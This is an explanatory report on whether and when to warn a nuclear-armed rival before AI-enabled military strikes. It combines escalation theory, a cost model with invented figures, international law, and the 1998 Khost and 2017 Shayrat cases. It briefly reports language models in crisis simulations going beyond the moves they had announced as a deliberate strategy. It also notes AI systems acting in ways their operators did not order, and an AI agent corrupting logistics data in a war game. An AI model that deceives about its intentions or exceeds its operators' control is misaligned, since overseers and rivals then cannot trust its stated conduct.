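# Warning a nuclear-armed rival before military operations that use AI: notification and deconfliction protocols

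## What it means to warn a rival before an operation, and what AI changes

Governments sometimes warn a rival before a military operation. When the rival has nuclear weapons, they usually do so because they fear its officers might mistake a limited strike, a drone flight or an intrusion into a computer network for the start of a much larger attack. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to plan such operations and, in part, to carry them out. This affects what a government can truthfully promise in a warning and how the rival interprets it.

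In a hypothetical case, country A is fighting country B, which has nuclear weapons. A's planning software analyses satellite images and intercepted radio traffic and ranks a drone depot on B's coast as the top target. It proposes an attack with forty small drones, on a route that bends north around B's air defences. An officer looks at the images for a few minutes, finds nothing wrong and approves the strike. A large radar stands nine kilometres from the depot, but the software lists it as off-limits, so nobody in the room gives it much thought.

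B's duty officers are focused on the radar, which they use to watch for ballistic missiles coming from A's direction. B has only three like it. The officers see forty objects on a path that leads to the radar, and they know nothing about the depot plan or A's list of things not to hit. If the radar stops working, B loses sight of any missiles that might follow, and the officers have minutes to tell their leaders what they think is happening.

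*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites several Ukrainian strikes with AI-enabled drones on Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 includes attacks by drones, as well as by aircraft and missiles, among the "aerospace attacks" that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons.

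### Notices, warnings and standing links

A notification is any message that tells another state about a military activity, before or after it happens. If A explained the depot raid to B the next morning, that would count. A pre-strike warning is narrower: a notification that goes out before a particular attack, either to its target or to another state that could misread it. "Tonight we will strike a depot on your coast; we will not touch the radar" would be one, and the hours between that message and the first explosion are its lead time. (Whether A would be wise to send it is another matter, since B could empty the depot.)

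Deconfliction is a continuing exchange of information that keeps two forces in the same area from colliding or firing on each other by mistake. If A and B both flew patrols over the same stretch of water, their officers might trade flight times and altitudes every day, whether or not a strike was planned, and never mention the depot. A crisis channel is a link for urgent messages, such as a hotline that governments or commanders keep ready. A could use it to send its warning, and B's officers could use it to ask what the forty drones are for, though they would get an answer only if someone on A's side knew it.

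### Who receives the warning

So far B has been both the target and the nuclear power, which is the hardest case. A warning lets B spoil the attack by moving the targeted drones or shooting at the incoming ones. But B's radar is also at risk, so B has the most cause for alarm if it gets no warning.

The depot could instead be across the border in country C, which has no nuclear weapons but has B's promise of protection. SIPRI notes that arrangements like NATO, or the union of Russia and Belarus, let members without nuclear weapons rely on a protector's possible use of them in response to aggression against any member. B would want to know how far the attack on its ally will go and whether its own forces will be attacked next. A can warn B without warning C, but it has to expect B to pass the warning on.

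Without the alliance, B has no stake in the depot and merely has forces nearby or lies under the drones' flight path. The only purpose of a warning is then to keep B's radar crews from mistaking the operation for an attack on B, as Russian crews nearly did with a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. A gives up less by warning B in this case, as long as B keeps the secret. A bystander state is any nuclear-armed state that is not the target but has forces nearby, lies under the flight path or protects the target. Protectors still need separate treatment, because they may feel bound to act even when they fully understand the attack.

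### How a limited strike becomes a nuclear alarm

Nuclear command and control means the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 such systems, and that a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors feed or could feed into them. Early warning is the part that detects launches, mainly with satellites and radars. It matters most to states that might fire before incoming missiles land, a posture known as launch on warning, which can leave leaders only minutes to decide. SIPRI puts Russia and the United States in that group. China and India, which typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, would take longer to launch, which gives them more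 time to discover a mistake.

Writers on escalation usually separate three routes to nuclear use. A state may escalate deliberately, accidentally through a malfunction or an unauthorised act, or inadvertently, when its rival reads a deliberate act as a graver threat than the state intended. The raid on the depot falls under inadvertent escalation, because A chose to attack the depot but did not intend to threaten B's nuclear forces. Pre-strike warnings exist mostly to prevent this third kind of escalation. They can do little to prevent a malfunction, although a prompt notification afterwards may help explain one.

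Systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces make inadvertent escalation more likely. SIPRI observes that the United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and that Russia's Iskander launchers fire missiles that may carry either kind of warhead. If an attacker blinds one of these satellites to protect its aircraft, the victim also loses warning of a nuclear attack and cannot tell why the attacker did it. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, adds that the nodes of a nuclear command network may be widely scattered and include civilian and dual-use equipment. An attacker may therefore not know that it has hit one.

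### Where armed forces use AI now

An AI-enabled operation is one in which AI selects targets, plans, steers vehicles or acts in networks, with or without a human approving each step. In the largest known example, the US-Israeli war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, humans still gave the orders. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software for the Pentagon, and 13,000 within a month. *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (NDTV, 2026) reports that Maven produced over 1,000 strike options on the first day from satellite images, drone footage, intercepted communications and more than 150 other feeds.

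Maven also does planning. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the software turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, compared the available weapons and gave a commander options. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well it worked in Iran, so outsiders can't tell how much of the pace came from AI and how much from the large number of aircraft and missiles. Iran also used AI to track and target tankers and US helicopters, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

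Autonomous vehicles are also spreading. The US Air Force and Navy are developing semi-autonomous drones to fly beside crewed fighters, and the US military already uses uncrewed boats for surveillance in the Middle East. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer. He said war is changing faster than the machinery that supports it, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The target date for establishing the command is 1 October 2027, and Congress still has to approve it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*.

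Some of the public evidence on operations in computer networks comes from games. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent playing China targeted the contractors who move supplies for the US military, then switched to corrupting the data that logistics software uses to forecast demand and route cargo. Such data corruption would worry anyone who relies on software to understand a crisis.

The use of AI to analyse warning data is the hardest to see from outside. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US defence institute, cites SIPRI research from February 2026 that documents Chinese use of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to evaluate threat patterns. Accounts differ on nuclear systems themselves. Shanahan found no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*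 describes the US, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to do so. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, take a position between the two, at least for the United States. They describe work that is under way, for instance to protect nuclear networks from hackers, but has lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Their account fits the known cases best. It does not rule out Shanahan's other worry, that AI in ordinary intelligence systems will shape what nuclear decision-makers believe without their knowing it.

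### Four changes that matter for warnings

The most obvious change is that both sides have less time. A thousand targets in a day means one every 86 seconds, which is too fast for any staff to consider whether a nuclear-armed neighbour might misread each strike. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, calls the time that operators have to review a target "exceedingly small". On the war's first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians. Media reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, though the Pentagon has yet to release its findings. If such a review can miss a school, it can also miss a radar whose destruction the neighbour might misread. The country receiving a warning has less time too. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window for verifying an incoming nuclear strike and weighing a response at roughly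 15 to 30 minutes, and says that hypersonic gliders, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, cut it to less than ten. A warning that arrives during that window is too late to prevent the alarm, and the receiver has to assess both at once.

AI may also behave in ways that the operator does not foresee. In a pre-strike warning, the sender predicts its own conduct, so the warning is only as reliable as the sender's control over its machines. Shanahan expects that with advanced AI it will be far harder to enforce what an agent must not do than to direct it towards a task. A promise not to interfere with a rival's radar requires this harder kind of control.

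An operator who has tested an AI system only in calm conditions should be cautious about promising a rival how it will behave in a crisis. Some evidence for this comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three language models played opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On an escalation scale where 1,000 stands for all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline, about the level of nuclear posturing, and 900 in games with one, above the threshold for threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Anyone who had seen only the games without a deadline would have predicted the others badly. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole jump. Language models playing national leaders are also very different from the software that steers a drone.

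Even after a warning, the receiver may not know whether a human ordered an attack. Suppose A sends its warning, and one of the forty drones turns and hits the radar anyway. A may have lied, or it may have lost control of the drone. If A did order the strike, it would have every reason to blame the software. The event may also be what specialists call an AI incident, in which an AI system does something harmful or alarming that its operators did not order or expect. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whose proposals appear in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, argues that a country under attack by an autonomous system might struggle to tell an accident from an order. Payne built the same uncertainty into his games. The program occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one, and only that player knew about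 the change. Twice this turned a drastic choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war.

Finally, software may process the warning before any person reads it. SIPRI judges that AI does well at puzzles, such as working out where a ballistic missile will land, and badly at mysteries, such as what a rival intends, which is what a warning is meant to make clear. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low. Once the conflict turned nuclear, it mostly went further than it had announced, as a deliberate strategy that GPT-5.2's written assessment mistook for poor self-calibration. Software that had learned to treat A's small, honest notices as reliable could make the same kind of mistake about a large, dishonest one. It could also mistake a harmless operation for an attack. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, presents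 a fictional scenario in which a US warship's AI takes a Chinese reconnaissance swarm for an attack and fires first, though this shows only that such a chain of events is conceivable.

### Whether AI makes nuclear crises more dangerous

Experts disagree about how AI affects strategic stability, and hardly any direct evidence exists. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, define strategic stability as a state of mutual deterrence in which neither rival has a rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use, and they think emerging technologies put it in question. Shanahan grants that AI could improve early warning and the tracking of a rival's forces, but expects the dangers of faster decisions and less human involvement to outweigh the gains. AI Frontiers argues that no leader would let a machine decide to launch missiles, and sees the danger in humans making that decision in a hurry and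 on worse information.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the Texas National Security Review, makes the fullest case on the other side. It argues that armed forces want their weapons to work and leaders dislike giving up control, so neither has much reason to hand early warning over to software that might fail. Software that recognises a launch sooner can also give leaders more time to think, though the article admits that it would have to learn from simulated attacks because there are so few real ones. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises escalate, while keeping humans in charge of any launch.

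Much of the dispute is about second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a first attack and could still hit back. According to the article, the more a state trusts these forces, the less willing it will be to use AI in risky ways. Jiang likewise expects classic deterrence to keep working as long as these forces remain reliable. In the invented case, if B has submarines that A cannot find, losing a radar is alarming, but B can wait and ask questions.

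This argument is good for some states but weak for others. SIPRI expects the large arsenals to stay survivable in the near term, but thinks smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable as AI improves the search for mobile launchers. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) goes further, arguing that a large enough lead in AI could let one power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. Even the reassuring article makes an exception for states that run nuclear and conventional forces through the same command systems, because a purely conventional war could put their nuclear forces at risk. B's officers, with forty drones closing on their radar, may well be in that position.

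## Deciding whether to warn

A's officers have approved the raid on the depot and must decide whether to warn B first. Staying silent would preserve surprise, but a warning may keep B's radar crews from mistaking forty drones for the start of a nuclear attack. The decision depends on the expected losses from warning B and from staying silent.

### Weighing a misreading against a spoiled raid

Let q be the chance that B misreads the raid if A says nothing, and q′ the chance that B misreads it after a warning. H is A's loss if B does misread it, V is what the raid is worth to A, and r is the chance that the warning ruins the raid. On average a warning saves (q − q′)H and costs rV, so A should warn if

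(q − q′)H > rV

Most misreadings would not end in nuclear war, so H is the average harm over everything B might do. Suppose a nuclear war would do A a million times as much harm as the raid's value, V, and one misreading in 500 would lead to such a war. Leaving aside smaller harms, H is then 2,000V.

In this example, which uses invented figures, H = 2,000V, and a warning cuts the chance of misreading from 0.5% to 0.1% but has a 20% chance of ruining the raid. The warning reduces expected harm by 0.4% of 2,000V, or 8V, and reduces the raid's expected value by 0.2V, so A should warn. The warning would break even if it cut the chance of misreading by only 0.01 percentage points.

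The rule assumes that the raid will go ahead, but with these figures A would do best to call it off. Even after a warning, the remaining 0.1% chance of misreading (q′) gives A an expected loss of 2V, while the raid is worth only 0.8V once A allows for the chance that the warning ruins it. A raid with a warning is worth doing only if q′ is below 0.04%.

Nobody can measure these probabilities. Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* quotes Melanie Sisson's observation that there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely any AI-powered military crisis is. The break-even figure is therefore more useful than the 8V. A's staff cannot know whether q is 0.5% or 0.2%, but they can ask whether a message to B would plausibly prevent at least one misreading in ten thousand such raids. With H this large, A would have to warn B about many operations. But if B had less than one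 chance in ten thousand of misreading a raid without a warning, no warning would be worth sending.

### How long before the raid

B needs time to check a message and get it to the radar crews. The people at the depot can use the same time to empty it, if they hear of the warning. Suppose that with a lead time of t hours the chance of misreading falls to q·e^(−mt), and the chance that the warning compromises the raid rises to 1 − e^(−kt). Here m measures how fast a warning clears up confusion and k how fast it gives the raid away. A's total expected cost is

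C(t) = qH·e^(−mt) + V(1 − e^(−kt))

A little more lead time reduces the first term at the rate mqH·e^(−mt) and increases the second at the rate kV·e^(−kt). The total is least where the two rates are equal, which, if m is larger than k, gives

t = ln(mqH/kV) / (m − k)

Suppose m is 3 per hour, so the chance of misreading halves every 14 minutes, and k is 0.2 per hour, so the chance of compromise reaches one half after about three and a half hours. With q and H as before, the best lead time is ln(150)/2.8, or about 1.8 hours.

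| Lead time | Chance of misreading | Chance of compromise | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0% | 10V |
| 15 minutes | 0.24% | 5% | 4.8V |
| 1 hour | 0.025% | 18% | 0.68V |
| 1.8 hours | 0.002% | 30% | 0.35V |
| 4 hours | under 0.001% | 55% | 0.55V |
| 24 hours | practically nil | 99% | 0.99V |

Sending the warning an hour later than the best lead time triples the expected loss, while sending it an hour earlier raises the loss by only about a quarter. A planner who is unsure of m or k should therefore warn a little early, at least while H is this large. But the formula doesn't account for warnings going stale. *Warning Civilians Prior to Attack under International Law* (Sharvit Baruch and Neuman, 2011) describes a warning that apparently reached the Yugoslav authorities eleven days before NATO bombed Belgrade's television station in 1999. Staff who had left the building came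 back because they thought the danger had passed.

The formula also assumes that a long enough warning removes nearly all the risk. That makes the raid worth doing with 1.8 hours' warning. The first calculation favored canceling it because it assumed that a 0.1% risk would remain even after a warning. A has to judge which assumption fits B better.

### When the answer changes

Suppose B's officers have reason to distrust A, and a warning can remove at most a tenth of the original risk, however early it comes. The best lead time falls to about 58 minutes, because longer notice still helps the depot's defenders but does less to calm the radar crews. The other nine-tenths of the risk remains whatever warning A sends. That leaves A with an expected loss of 9V, so it should again cancel the operation. If B takes the message as cover for something worse, q′ is higher than q and the warning does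 harm even if nobody leaks it.

Silence is better when H is small. Suppose B is a distant bystander whose warheads are in storage, so the harm to A from a misreading, H, is only 20V. The original warning, with its 20% chance of ruining the raid, would reduce the expected harm from a misreading by 0.08V but reduce the expected value of the raid by 0.2V. It breaks even only when H reaches 50V. If A can choose the lead time, then under the formula some warning is better than none whenever H is above about 13V, but at 20V the best lead time is nine minutes and the gain is too small to be worth the trouble.

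Who receives the warning matters more than when it is sent. Suppose the depot belongs to B, whose staff start moving the drones as soon as they hear, so k rises from 0.2 to 1 per hour. The best lead time hardly changes, at about 1.7 hours, but the raid fails about four times in five. Warning B is still better than surprising it, but A loses most of what it wanted from the raid and should look for another target. If B is a discreet bystander and k is 0.05, A can give more than two hours' notice with a 10% chance of compromise.

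### What AI does to the figures

AI probably raises the risk of escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how fear of losing a conventional war at machine speed could push states towards launching nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or towards giving local commanders advance authority to launch. It adds that speed makes people rely on snap judgements. However, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, thought it unclear whether using AI escalates a conflict in itself. The autonomous weapons reportedly used in Ukraine did not seem to provoke more retaliation than remotely piloted drones. But those were mostly ordinary battlefield weapons, so they are weaker evidence of how a rival would react to a swarm near an early-warning radar.

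A drone that strays into the radar could undo the warning and raise q′. Shoker and colleagues suggest that states share their models' test results and known faults. A later claim that a system malfunctioned would then be easier to believe.

H may also rise if AI makes B's second-strike forces easier to find, because B would then be more likely to use those forces after a misreading. AI could help find mobile launchers, and could also help sensors track submarines through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

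When software proposes a thousand targets in a day, V is probably small for most of them. Under the rule, A should then warn more often, but no staff can send a thousand notices a day, so each notice would have to cover a whole area or a night's operations. But if the software finds a launcher that will move in ten minutes, A will lose the target by waiting almost two hours for a notice to take effect.

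AI probably also raises r and k, because the target's own software could match a vague notice against satellite images and radio traffic to work out where the attack will fall. This is a guess based on what such software already does for attackers. The target's software could also raise m by translating the notice and getting it to the radar crews quickly, or lower m by putting it in the wrong queue.

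### The case for silence

Commanders who oppose warnings usually argue first that they would lose surprise. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman, drawing on their experience as Israeli military lawyers, give the example of Israel's July 2006 strike on Hezbollah's long-range rockets. A warning would have let Hezbollah move the rockets, and B could move its drones just as easily. But surprise matters less against a runway or a bridge, which cannot be moved, and A loses surprise only if the target learns that the strike is coming.

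A warning can also endanger A's own forces. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman point out that a warning about a fixed target may not reduce the mission's chance of success but may still expose the aircraft to fire on their way home. NATO officials reportedly told Amnesty International that they had given no specific warning before the Belgrade bombing because it would have endangered the pilots. To include this danger in the rule, A adds to V the value it places on the crews it might lose. If that value is 20V, a 20% chance of an ambush means an expected loss of 4.2V, and A should still warn. At 40% the expected loss is 8.4V, slightly more than the warning saves. The forty drones in the depot raid have nobody aboard, so this danger matters little there, though it could be decisive if crewed fighters flew with them.

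Even a friendly bystander may leak the warning. Its officials might sympathise with the target, or the target might be tapping their telephones. A can reduce this risk by warning later and in less detail. B's radar crews need to know when and where the drones will appear and what they will stay away from, but not the name of the depot. A has to include the remaining risk in r.

The argument from secret capabilities has the best scholarship behind it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, start from the fact that some capabilities, unlike tanks or missiles, may stop working once the enemy learns about them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but after a spy ring told Moscow, the Americans took years to recover part of that ability.

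Green and Long suggest that a government deciding whether to reveal a capability ask how unique it is and how easily the adversary could counter it. They apply this to CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems, including nuclear ones. The programme is known from East German intelligence. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses cheaply, so concealment was the obvious choice. After the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, however, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. The intercept capability was useful but hardly unique, and changing procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

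Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, identify much the same conditions for revealing secrets in long peacetime competitions. A warning just before a strike comes at a worse time to reveal them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, accepts that the case for concealment is stronger in a crisis or war, because a watchful enemy can adapt before the fighting. This work supports staying silent if a warning would expose a unique and fragile capability.

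Most warnings need not expose a secret capability. Green and Long discuss signals meant to deter, where the sender has to convince a rival that it can do something and the rival is likely to disbelieve a bare claim. A state warning of a limited raid only has to convince its rival that the raid is limited. It can give the time, the area and the number of aircraft without mentioning its planning software. Holmes similarly argues that a state can show it can hit ships from a certain distance while keeping the technical data secret. Shoker and colleagues think much the same is possible with AI, since test results are less likely to expose how a model was built. Warning is harder when an operation depends on an unrepaired flaw in the target's software, because even a hint may lead the target to fix it.

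A government can also protect a secret by revealing what a technology does and lying about how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets see that the technology worked while feeding them false details. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes disclosures meant to provoke rivals into spending money on countermeasures to something they only partly understand. Such deception is dangerous for a government that also wants to send warnings, because a rival that catches it lying about its aircraft has less reason to believe those warnings.

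Secrecy can also lead an official to send a false warning without knowing it. Green and Long note that very few American officials have routine access to all the secret programmes run by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and those few are very busy. The officer who writes "we will not touch the radar" may not know about a separate plan to jam it that night. Someone with access to both plans has to check the promise before A sends it.

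The last argument is that warnings set a precedent. If A warns B before three raids and then stays silent before a fourth, B may take the silence as a sign that this raid is different. If that doubles q for the fourth raid, from 0.5% to 1%, A loses 10V, which is more than the 7.8V it gained from any one warning. The simple rule leaves out this loss because it treats each raid separately.

A can limit the damage by announcing in advance which operations it will warn about, such as any strike within fifty kilometres of an early-warning site. B then learns nothing from A's silence about other raids, provided A keeps to its rule.

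### Partial warnings

A can also choose a late notice, a middle option between a full warning and silence that gives the target little time to react. In the table, fifteen minutes' notice roughly halves the chance of misreading, with a 5% chance of compromise. A must count the fifteen minutes back from the moment B's radar could first detect the drones, because B's officers may have been watching them for an hour by the time they reach the depot.

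A vague notice leaves out the time or the target. During the Korean War, according to Sharvit Baruch and Neuman, UN forces told civilians in general terms to stay away from war industries, to avoid alerting air defences to a particular raid. Civilians can act on that advice, but radar crews told only of "operations in the region this week" can't tell whether forty objects on their screens are part of those operations. A vague notice to B should therefore leave out the depot but state exactly what A will not attack.

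If the target is in a third country, A can warn B without warning the target. This is often the best choice, unless B is the target's protector and likely to pass the warning on.

Finally, A can send a notice at the moment of impact, when it can no longer spoil the attack. The lead-time formula gives this notice no value because it assumes that B misreads the raid either at once or never. But B's leaders may argue for several minutes about what has happened, and a message could still reach them in that time. Since r is practically zero, even a small reduction in misreading makes the notice worth sending. A should send at least this notice whenever it has decided against an earlier warning and B could plausibly mistake the raid for something larger.

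### What the law asks

International law requires some warnings, but mostly for other purposes. Hague Convention III of 1907 forbids its parties to begin hostilities against each other without "previous and explicit warning" (U.S. State Department text). The warning can be an ultimatum or a declaration of war that gives reasons. A and B are already fighting, so the convention does not require A to warn B before the depot raid.

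International law requires little warning even at the start of a war. *Declared and Undeclared Wars* (Värk 2017) recounts how the 1907 Hague conference voted down a Dutch general's proposal to require 24 hours between declaration and attack, so an attacker could declare war and still achieve surprise. The UN Charter now prohibits force whether or not a state declares war, and the paper concludes that a declaration makes practically no legal difference. It also mentions an arbitrator's ruling that a Pakistani president's radio address to his own people was not a declaration of war, because he had not directed it at India's government. A government that wants credit for warning a rival should likewise address the warning to that rival.

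The convention's second article, which is closer to the bystander's situation, requires states at war to notify neutral powers "without delay". The state of war does not take effect for a neutral power until it receives the notice, unless it clearly knew already. If A went to war with C while B stayed neutral, A would have to notify B of the war but would not have to warn B before each raid.

Article 57(2)(c) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires attackers to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". Sharvit Baruch and Neuman find four usual grounds for the exception: the mission requires surprise, a warning would endanger the attacking forces, there is no time to warn, or there is no means of delivering the warning. They regard the duty as customary law, which also binds states that have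 not ratified the Protocol, including the United States and Israel.

If civilians work at the depot, A may have to warn them even if it would rather not warn B, and B's armed forces will hear of the warning. A could withhold the warning on the grounds that it needs surprise, since the drones are easy to move. But the workers would then still be inside, and A would have to count their likely deaths when judging whether the attack is proportionate. Those deaths could make an otherwise lawful raid unlawful.

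Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that uses force in self-defence must report its measures to the Security Council "immediately" afterwards. If A reported the raid the next morning, B's diplomats would read the explanation hours after B's radar crews had to decide what the drones were.

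## What happened when states warned before striking

In the worked example, A's best option was to warn B a little under two hours before the raid. Governments that warned a nuclear-armed state before a real strike have often given less notice, and some said very little about where the missiles or bombs would land. Officials have described seven cases since 1998 in enough detail to compare. The nuclear-armed state was a bystander in four of them and the target in three.

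### Missiles over Pakistan, August 1998

Thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, US Navy ships in the Arabian Sea fired cruise missiles at camps near Khost in Afghanistan, where the CIA expected to find Osama bin Laden. The missiles had to cross Pakistan. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons that May, so any Pakistani officer who saw the missiles had good reason to suspect India first.

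President Clinton's advisers were divided over what to tell Pakistan. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, citing Clinton's memoir, reported that US officials did not want to give notice because they feared Pakistan would alert al-Qaeda. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, feared that without notice Pakistan might blame India and retaliate, "conceivably even with nuclear weapons".

US officials decided to deliver the warning at a dinner. Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, testified at the 9/11 Commission's *Eighth Public Hearing* that General Joseph Ralston, vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, dined with General Jehangir Karamat, the head of Pakistan's army, and told him that missiles were crossing into Pakistani airspace at that moment. *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter of the commission's final report, adds that Ralston was meant to assure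 Karamat that the missiles were not coming from India. Clinton also telephoned Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, at some point in those two days.

Pakistan did not retaliate. It is hard to say whether the dinner had anything to do with that, because Berger did not mention whether Karamat then called his air-defence crews, and there was very little time left to reach them.

The strike killed 20 to 30 people in the camps and probably missed bin Laden by a few hours. Officials in Washington suspected that someone in Pakistan had tipped off bin Laden or the Taliban. Berger doubted it because the missiles had apparently also killed Pakistani intelligence officers, and he thought their service would have got them out if it had known of the attack. His argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a single official with friends in the Taliban could have tipped them off without telling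 his colleagues.

The timing is better evidence about whether Ralston's remarks at the dinner tipped off bin Laden. A Tomahawk takes a little over an hour to fly from Pakistan's coast to Khost. If bin Laden left several hours before the missiles arrived, he left before Ralston said anything. A leak is still possible, but it would have to have come from someone who had earlier learned of the attack or guessed it.

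So the United States got most of what it wanted by giving very late notice, which is roughly what the lead-time argument recommends when the bystander's army has close ties to the target. This would have been hard to repeat, because after August 1998 Pakistani officials would have taken a sudden dinner request from a senior American general as a sign of a coming strike. Berger said that Clinton later kept submarines within six hours of a strike in case bin Laden was located again, and that his team would have found some way to deal with the overflight problem.

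### An hour's notice at Shayrat, April 2017

On 4 April 2017, a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhoun killed or injured hundreds of people. The United States blamed the Syrian government and decided to strike Shayrat, the air base from which it believed the aircraft had come. Russia, Syria's protector, had troops and helicopters there. Defense News' *The DoD's play-by-play of the Syria missile strikes* (2017) reports that up to 100 Russians were at the base and gives the Pentagon's timeline. President Trump's order reached the Pentagon at 4:30 p.m. Washington time. Two destroyers launched their Tomahawk missiles at 7:40 p.m., and 59 of them hit the base at 8:40 p.m.

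According to a Pentagon statement, US forces warned the Russian military over the deconfliction line that the two countries had set up to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. The Pentagon's spokesman said there were "multiple" conversations with Russian forces that day, according to SBS's *Russia warned before US attack in Syria*. In the last one, the Americans said they would strike the base in one hour, a senior US official told CNN (*U.S. Gave Russia One-Hour Warning on Syria Strikes*, 2017). They did not tell the Russians to get their people out, but the official thought the meaning was clear enough.

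Russian media instead reported two hours of warning, according to *Russian Air Defense and the US Strike on Al-Shayrat* (McDermott, 2017). The explicit warning went out at about the time the ships launched their missiles if the American official is right, or an hour earlier if the Russian reports are. Either way, the United States waited at least two hours after the president's order before it named the target and the time.

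Washington warned Russia through a call between officers, which let it avoid appearing to ask permission. It could hardly have done that with a call between presidents. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Secretary of State Rex Tillerson* (2017), Tillerson said that nobody had contacted Moscow or President Putin, that the United States had sought no approval from any Russian, and that the two militaries had simply followed their agreement. H. R. McMaster, the national security adviser, said the purpose was to reduce the chance of Russian casualties. Officials quoted by Ferdinando (2017), in *U.S. Strike Designed to Deter Assad Regime's Use of Chemical Weapons*, said the warning was also meant to avoid misinterpretation.

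The notice probably mattered more at Shayrat than it would have at a base where Russia could detect incoming missiles. McDermott cites Russian air-defence specialists who calculated that the S-400 and S-300 batteries on the coast could detect a Tomahawk flying 50 or 60 metres above the ground from only a few dozen kilometres away. Shayrat is about 200 kilometres from the S-400s at Latakia. Without a warning, the Russians on the base might have learned of the attack from the explosions, with no way of knowing whether they were the target.

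The Russians apparently moved to safety, according to the official CNN cited. The Kremlin confirmed that it had received a warning but would not say whether it had evacuated anyone. The missiles avoided the Russian compound at the north end of the base. Russia still called the strike an aggression and announced that it would suspend the hotline that had apparently carried the warning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. missile strike in Syria dashes hope of improving ties with Russia* (2017). Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev wrote that the attack had put the United States on the verge of military clashes with Russia. Alexander Vershbow, a former US ambassador in Moscow, correctly predicted that harsh words but no further escalation would follow in the next few days.

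It is harder to establish whether the warning made the strike less effective. A Syrian military source told the news agency AFP, in Raw Story's *Source*, that Syria had known "hours" beforehand and had moved a number of aircraft out of Shayrat and taken precautions elsewhere. Justin Bronk, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Russia vows to strengthen Syrian air defences after US strike* (2017), thought the Russians would have passed the warning to the Syrian air force at once. That is likely, but the Syrian source did not say who had warned Syria, and "hours" is longer than the one hour that the Americans say they gave. American leaders had also talked publicly about a response for two days, so Syria could have moved some of those aircraft without any help from Moscow.

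The two sides also disagree about the damage. The Pentagon believed it had destroyed about 20 aircraft, but admitted that some were inside bunkers and hard to count. The Syrian source said nine were out of service, and Russian reports claimed that only 23 missiles had reached the base. If Syria did save a dozen aircraft, the United States may not have minded much. It had chosen a limited strike to deter further chemical attacks, and had left the runway alone partly for that reason. Each aircraft on the ground was worth little compared with the harm from killing a hundred Russians.

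### The Russian aircraft off Latakia, September 2018

Israel had a similar arrangement with Russia and used it on the night of 17 September 2018, when four Israeli F-16s attacked a site near Latakia on the Syrian coast. A Russian Il-20 reconnaissance plane was flying nearby. Syrian crews fired a missile at what they took for an Israeli aircraft and shot down the Il-20, killing all 15 people on board.

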